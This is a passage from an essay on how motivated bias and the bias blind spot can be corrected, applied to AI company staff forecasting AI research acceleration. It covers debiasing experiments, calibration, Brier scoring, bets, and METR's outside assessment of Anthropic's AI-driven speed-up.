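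Mandel and colleagues also questioned whether the blind spot is a mistake. Researchers usually tell people that psychologists have found a bias in most of the population, and then ask how biased the average person is. Someone who answers "quite biased" may just be repeating what she has read, and that information tells her less about her own bias. As this explanation predicts, people's ratings of others were more alike than their ratings of themselves. People's reliance on introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in the size of their blind spots.

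These surveys may therefore exaggerate how wrong people are about themselves. Experiments that measured both a bias and people's awareness of it provide better evidence. The agents who valued a company for its buyer or seller, for example, knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much.

### Warnings, lists of weaknesses and training

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tried several remedies on people negotiating the motorcycle lawsuit, in which plaintiffs expected larger awards than defendants did. Some negotiators read a description of this bias. Their predictions stayed just as far apart and they settled no more often, but they did come to expect bias from their opponents. An AI researcher who reads about motivated reasoning might likewise become more likely to suspect bias in professors who disagree with her.

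A more specific instruction worked much better. The researchers told 23 pairs that people often fail to think about the weaknesses in their own case, and had them list those weaknesses before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,674, compared with $21,783 for the 26 pairs who made no list. One pair that made lists failed to settle, compared with nine that didn't. In another version, writing the best argument they could for the other side didn't bring negotiators' predictions any closer. This is surprising because debaters readily came to believe the side they had to argue, though they didn't already have a side of their own to defend.

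Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston compared two instructions in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies with conflicting findings on whether it deterred murder. Without special instructions, each group found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and their opinions moved further apart. Telling students to be as objective as a judge or juror made no difference. But the bias disappeared when students had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

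The students who tried to be objective probably thought they already were, whereas the second instruction gave students something specific to do. An AI researcher could follow that instruction when a new model does well on a test, by asking whether she would still think the test was good if the model had failed.

Exercises like these don't always work. Spamann tried a corrective exercise with his law students, and their bias towards the side he had assigned them persisted. Asking for too many objections can backfire. In 2002 experiments by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, people asked for ten ways a past event could have turned out differently became more convinced that it had been inevitable than people asked for two. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there weren't many.

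Looking at past results can help people forecast their own work. Pronin describes a study in which students were too optimistic about when they would finish their projects because they focused on their good intentions. Their predictions improved when the researchers had them consider how earlier projects had gone. An AI company could ask its staff how long past research projects took before asking when they will finish the next stage of automation. But nobody has automated AI research before, so people would still disagree about which projects to compare it with.

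Training can have more lasting effects. In a 2015 study, Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested computer games that led players into biased judgements, showed them their mistakes and gave them practice. Players were less biased immediately afterwards and about two months later, and the games worked better than an instructional video. In a later study with Anne-Laure Sellier and Irene Scopelliti, business students solved a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing it was connected to the training. Those who had already been trained were less likely to choose the solution that merely confirmed their first idea. But no participant in either study stood to gain millions of dollars from the biased answer.

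Calibration training teaches people to give probabilities that match how often things happen. In a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, volunteers with less than an hour of training were 6% to 11% more accurate than those with none. The volunteers could also practise on hundreds of questions about world events, most of which had answers within months. Someone who forecasts AI self-improvement gets much less feedback. Even if she is well calibrated about elections, she might not be about the company whose shares she owns.

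### How large a correction to make

METR ran the trial in which programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so its staff are unusually aware of how badly people judge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, its own employees reported smaller gains from AI in the value of their work than any other group.

METR considered four explanations for its staff's lower answers. The staff may have remembered the trial and lowered their answers towards the truth, or lowered them too far. Their work may differ from that of the other people surveyed, or they may be less free to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

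Differences in who chose to answer may also have affected the results. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email took part, while its staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate. Keen users of AI are probably more willing to answer a stranger's questions about it, so the email respondents may have included a larger share of enthusiasts. METR could test whether its staff had overcorrected by measuring their work with and without AI. If they had reported a gain of 1.2 and the true gain was 1.5, they would have overcorrected.

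Anthropic said its staff's March estimate of a fourfold uplift was probably a bit high and cited METR's research, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Correcting for the error that programmers made in METR's trial would lower the estimate by about a third. That is a larger reduction than Anthropic suggested, though it may be too large for newer tools.

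Several people may also correct for the same bias without realising that others already have. Suppose insiders' dates for automated AI research are typically two years too early. A researcher who expects it in 2028 adds two years and tells a journalist 2030. The journalist, who also knows about the bias, writes 2032, and a reader who knows about it assumes 2034. The researcher could prevent this by giving both her original date and her correction. Anthropic did something similar when it published its staff's estimate along with its own doubts about it.

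Well-informed outsiders, including Greenblatt and METR's own team, may have overcorrected in 2026, when they expected much less acceleration than METR later found. METR's researchers had shown that programmers could be badly wrong about AI's benefits, and may then have become too reluctant to believe reports of large benefits. But outsiders also lacked the results from unreleased models, which alone could explain their low expectations.

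### Procedures that don't rely on self-knowledge

Other people may be able to measure a researcher's bias even if she can't detect it herself. She could write down probabilities for questions that will have answers within a year, such as whether the company's next model will pass a particular test, and let someone else score them. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 54% scores 0.21 if the event happens and 0.29 if it doesn't.

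The Brier score rewards people for saying what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what she says. The second is smallest when q equals p, so she expects her best score if she is honest.

Honesty doesn't correct a sincere bias, and Mayraz's students stayed biased even when he paid them for accuracy. A forecaster's track record is more useful than such a reward. If events she gives a 54% chance happen only 30% of the time, listeners can lower her next forecast without knowing her motives. They would need about 30 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an error that large, and about 360 if her bias had only raised 30% to 37%. These numbers assume that the questions are independent, but one breakthrough could settle many questions about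 AI at once.

Written forecasts take little time, but they can embarrass their authors, and a company's lawyers may not want dated predictions that investors could use in court. Many of the best questions also concern a company's internal results, so the company can decide whether outsiders learn the answers. A researcher who is well calibrated about next year may still be too hopeful about 2028.

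Analysts can also fix their methods before they see a result. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, depended heavily on its assumptions about the test tasks. An analyst who knew what estimate each assumption produced might think an assumption was more reasonable because it gave the answer she preferred. Some physicists avoid this by adding a secret number to their data and removing it only after they have settled on a method. Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter recommended in 2015 that other sciences try such techniques. Staff who judge whether their company has crossed an acceleration threshold could do the same, though it would slow them down and make some errors harder to spot. It would also help less if they had already seen how good the new models were.

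Bets make people state their disagreement precisely. A researcher who puts the chance that AI research is automated by 2028 at 54% could bet against a sceptic who puts it at 30%. If she stakes $42 and he stakes $58, each expects to gain $12 by their own estimate. They would first have to agree on what counts as automation, which may be more useful than the bet itself. But they would have to set the money aside for years, and $42 is trivial compared with the value of her shares. Because she would win in the same circumstances that made her shares valuable, the bet would also slightly increase her financial interest in fast progress.

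One bet also shows little about who reasoned better. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over the next ten years. Simon won, but Ehrlich would have won the same bet in many other ten-year periods. Company staff could make hundreds of bets, but a company might reasonably forbid them to bet with outsiders, who would be likely to lose because staff often know the results of internal tests first.

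People without a stake could make their own forecasts from the same data. They would need time to understand the data, and someone would have to pay them. Experts who know enough to do this quickly often have friends at AI companies or hope to work for one. The company would choose what to show them, and could make them sign agreements limiting what they said afterwards.

Outside measurement takes more work but relies less on anyone's judgement of the future. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. That is a small expense for a large AI company, but few organisations have people who can do the work. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, and that much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

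Under the terms METR describes, Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some removals hard to describe without revealing their content. A plausible reason for the removals is that Anthropic wanted to keep useful methods from its rivals, but readers still have to take METR's word about the missing evidence.

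METR is probably a better source than a company judging itself, but it could do the assessment only because Anthropic agreed to it. A company that expects an embarrassing result can refuse, so the published assessments may come mostly from companies that expect results they like. Companies can also publish their conclusions without the underlying data. Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic didn't publish in full, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

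Before an assessment begins, the company and the evaluator could agree on a few measurements that the evaluator will publish regardless of the results. They could also let a government agency or another independent body decide which details are too sensitive to release. Either arrangement might give competitors some useful information, but the company would have to decide what to keep secret before it knew which results it would prefer to hide.
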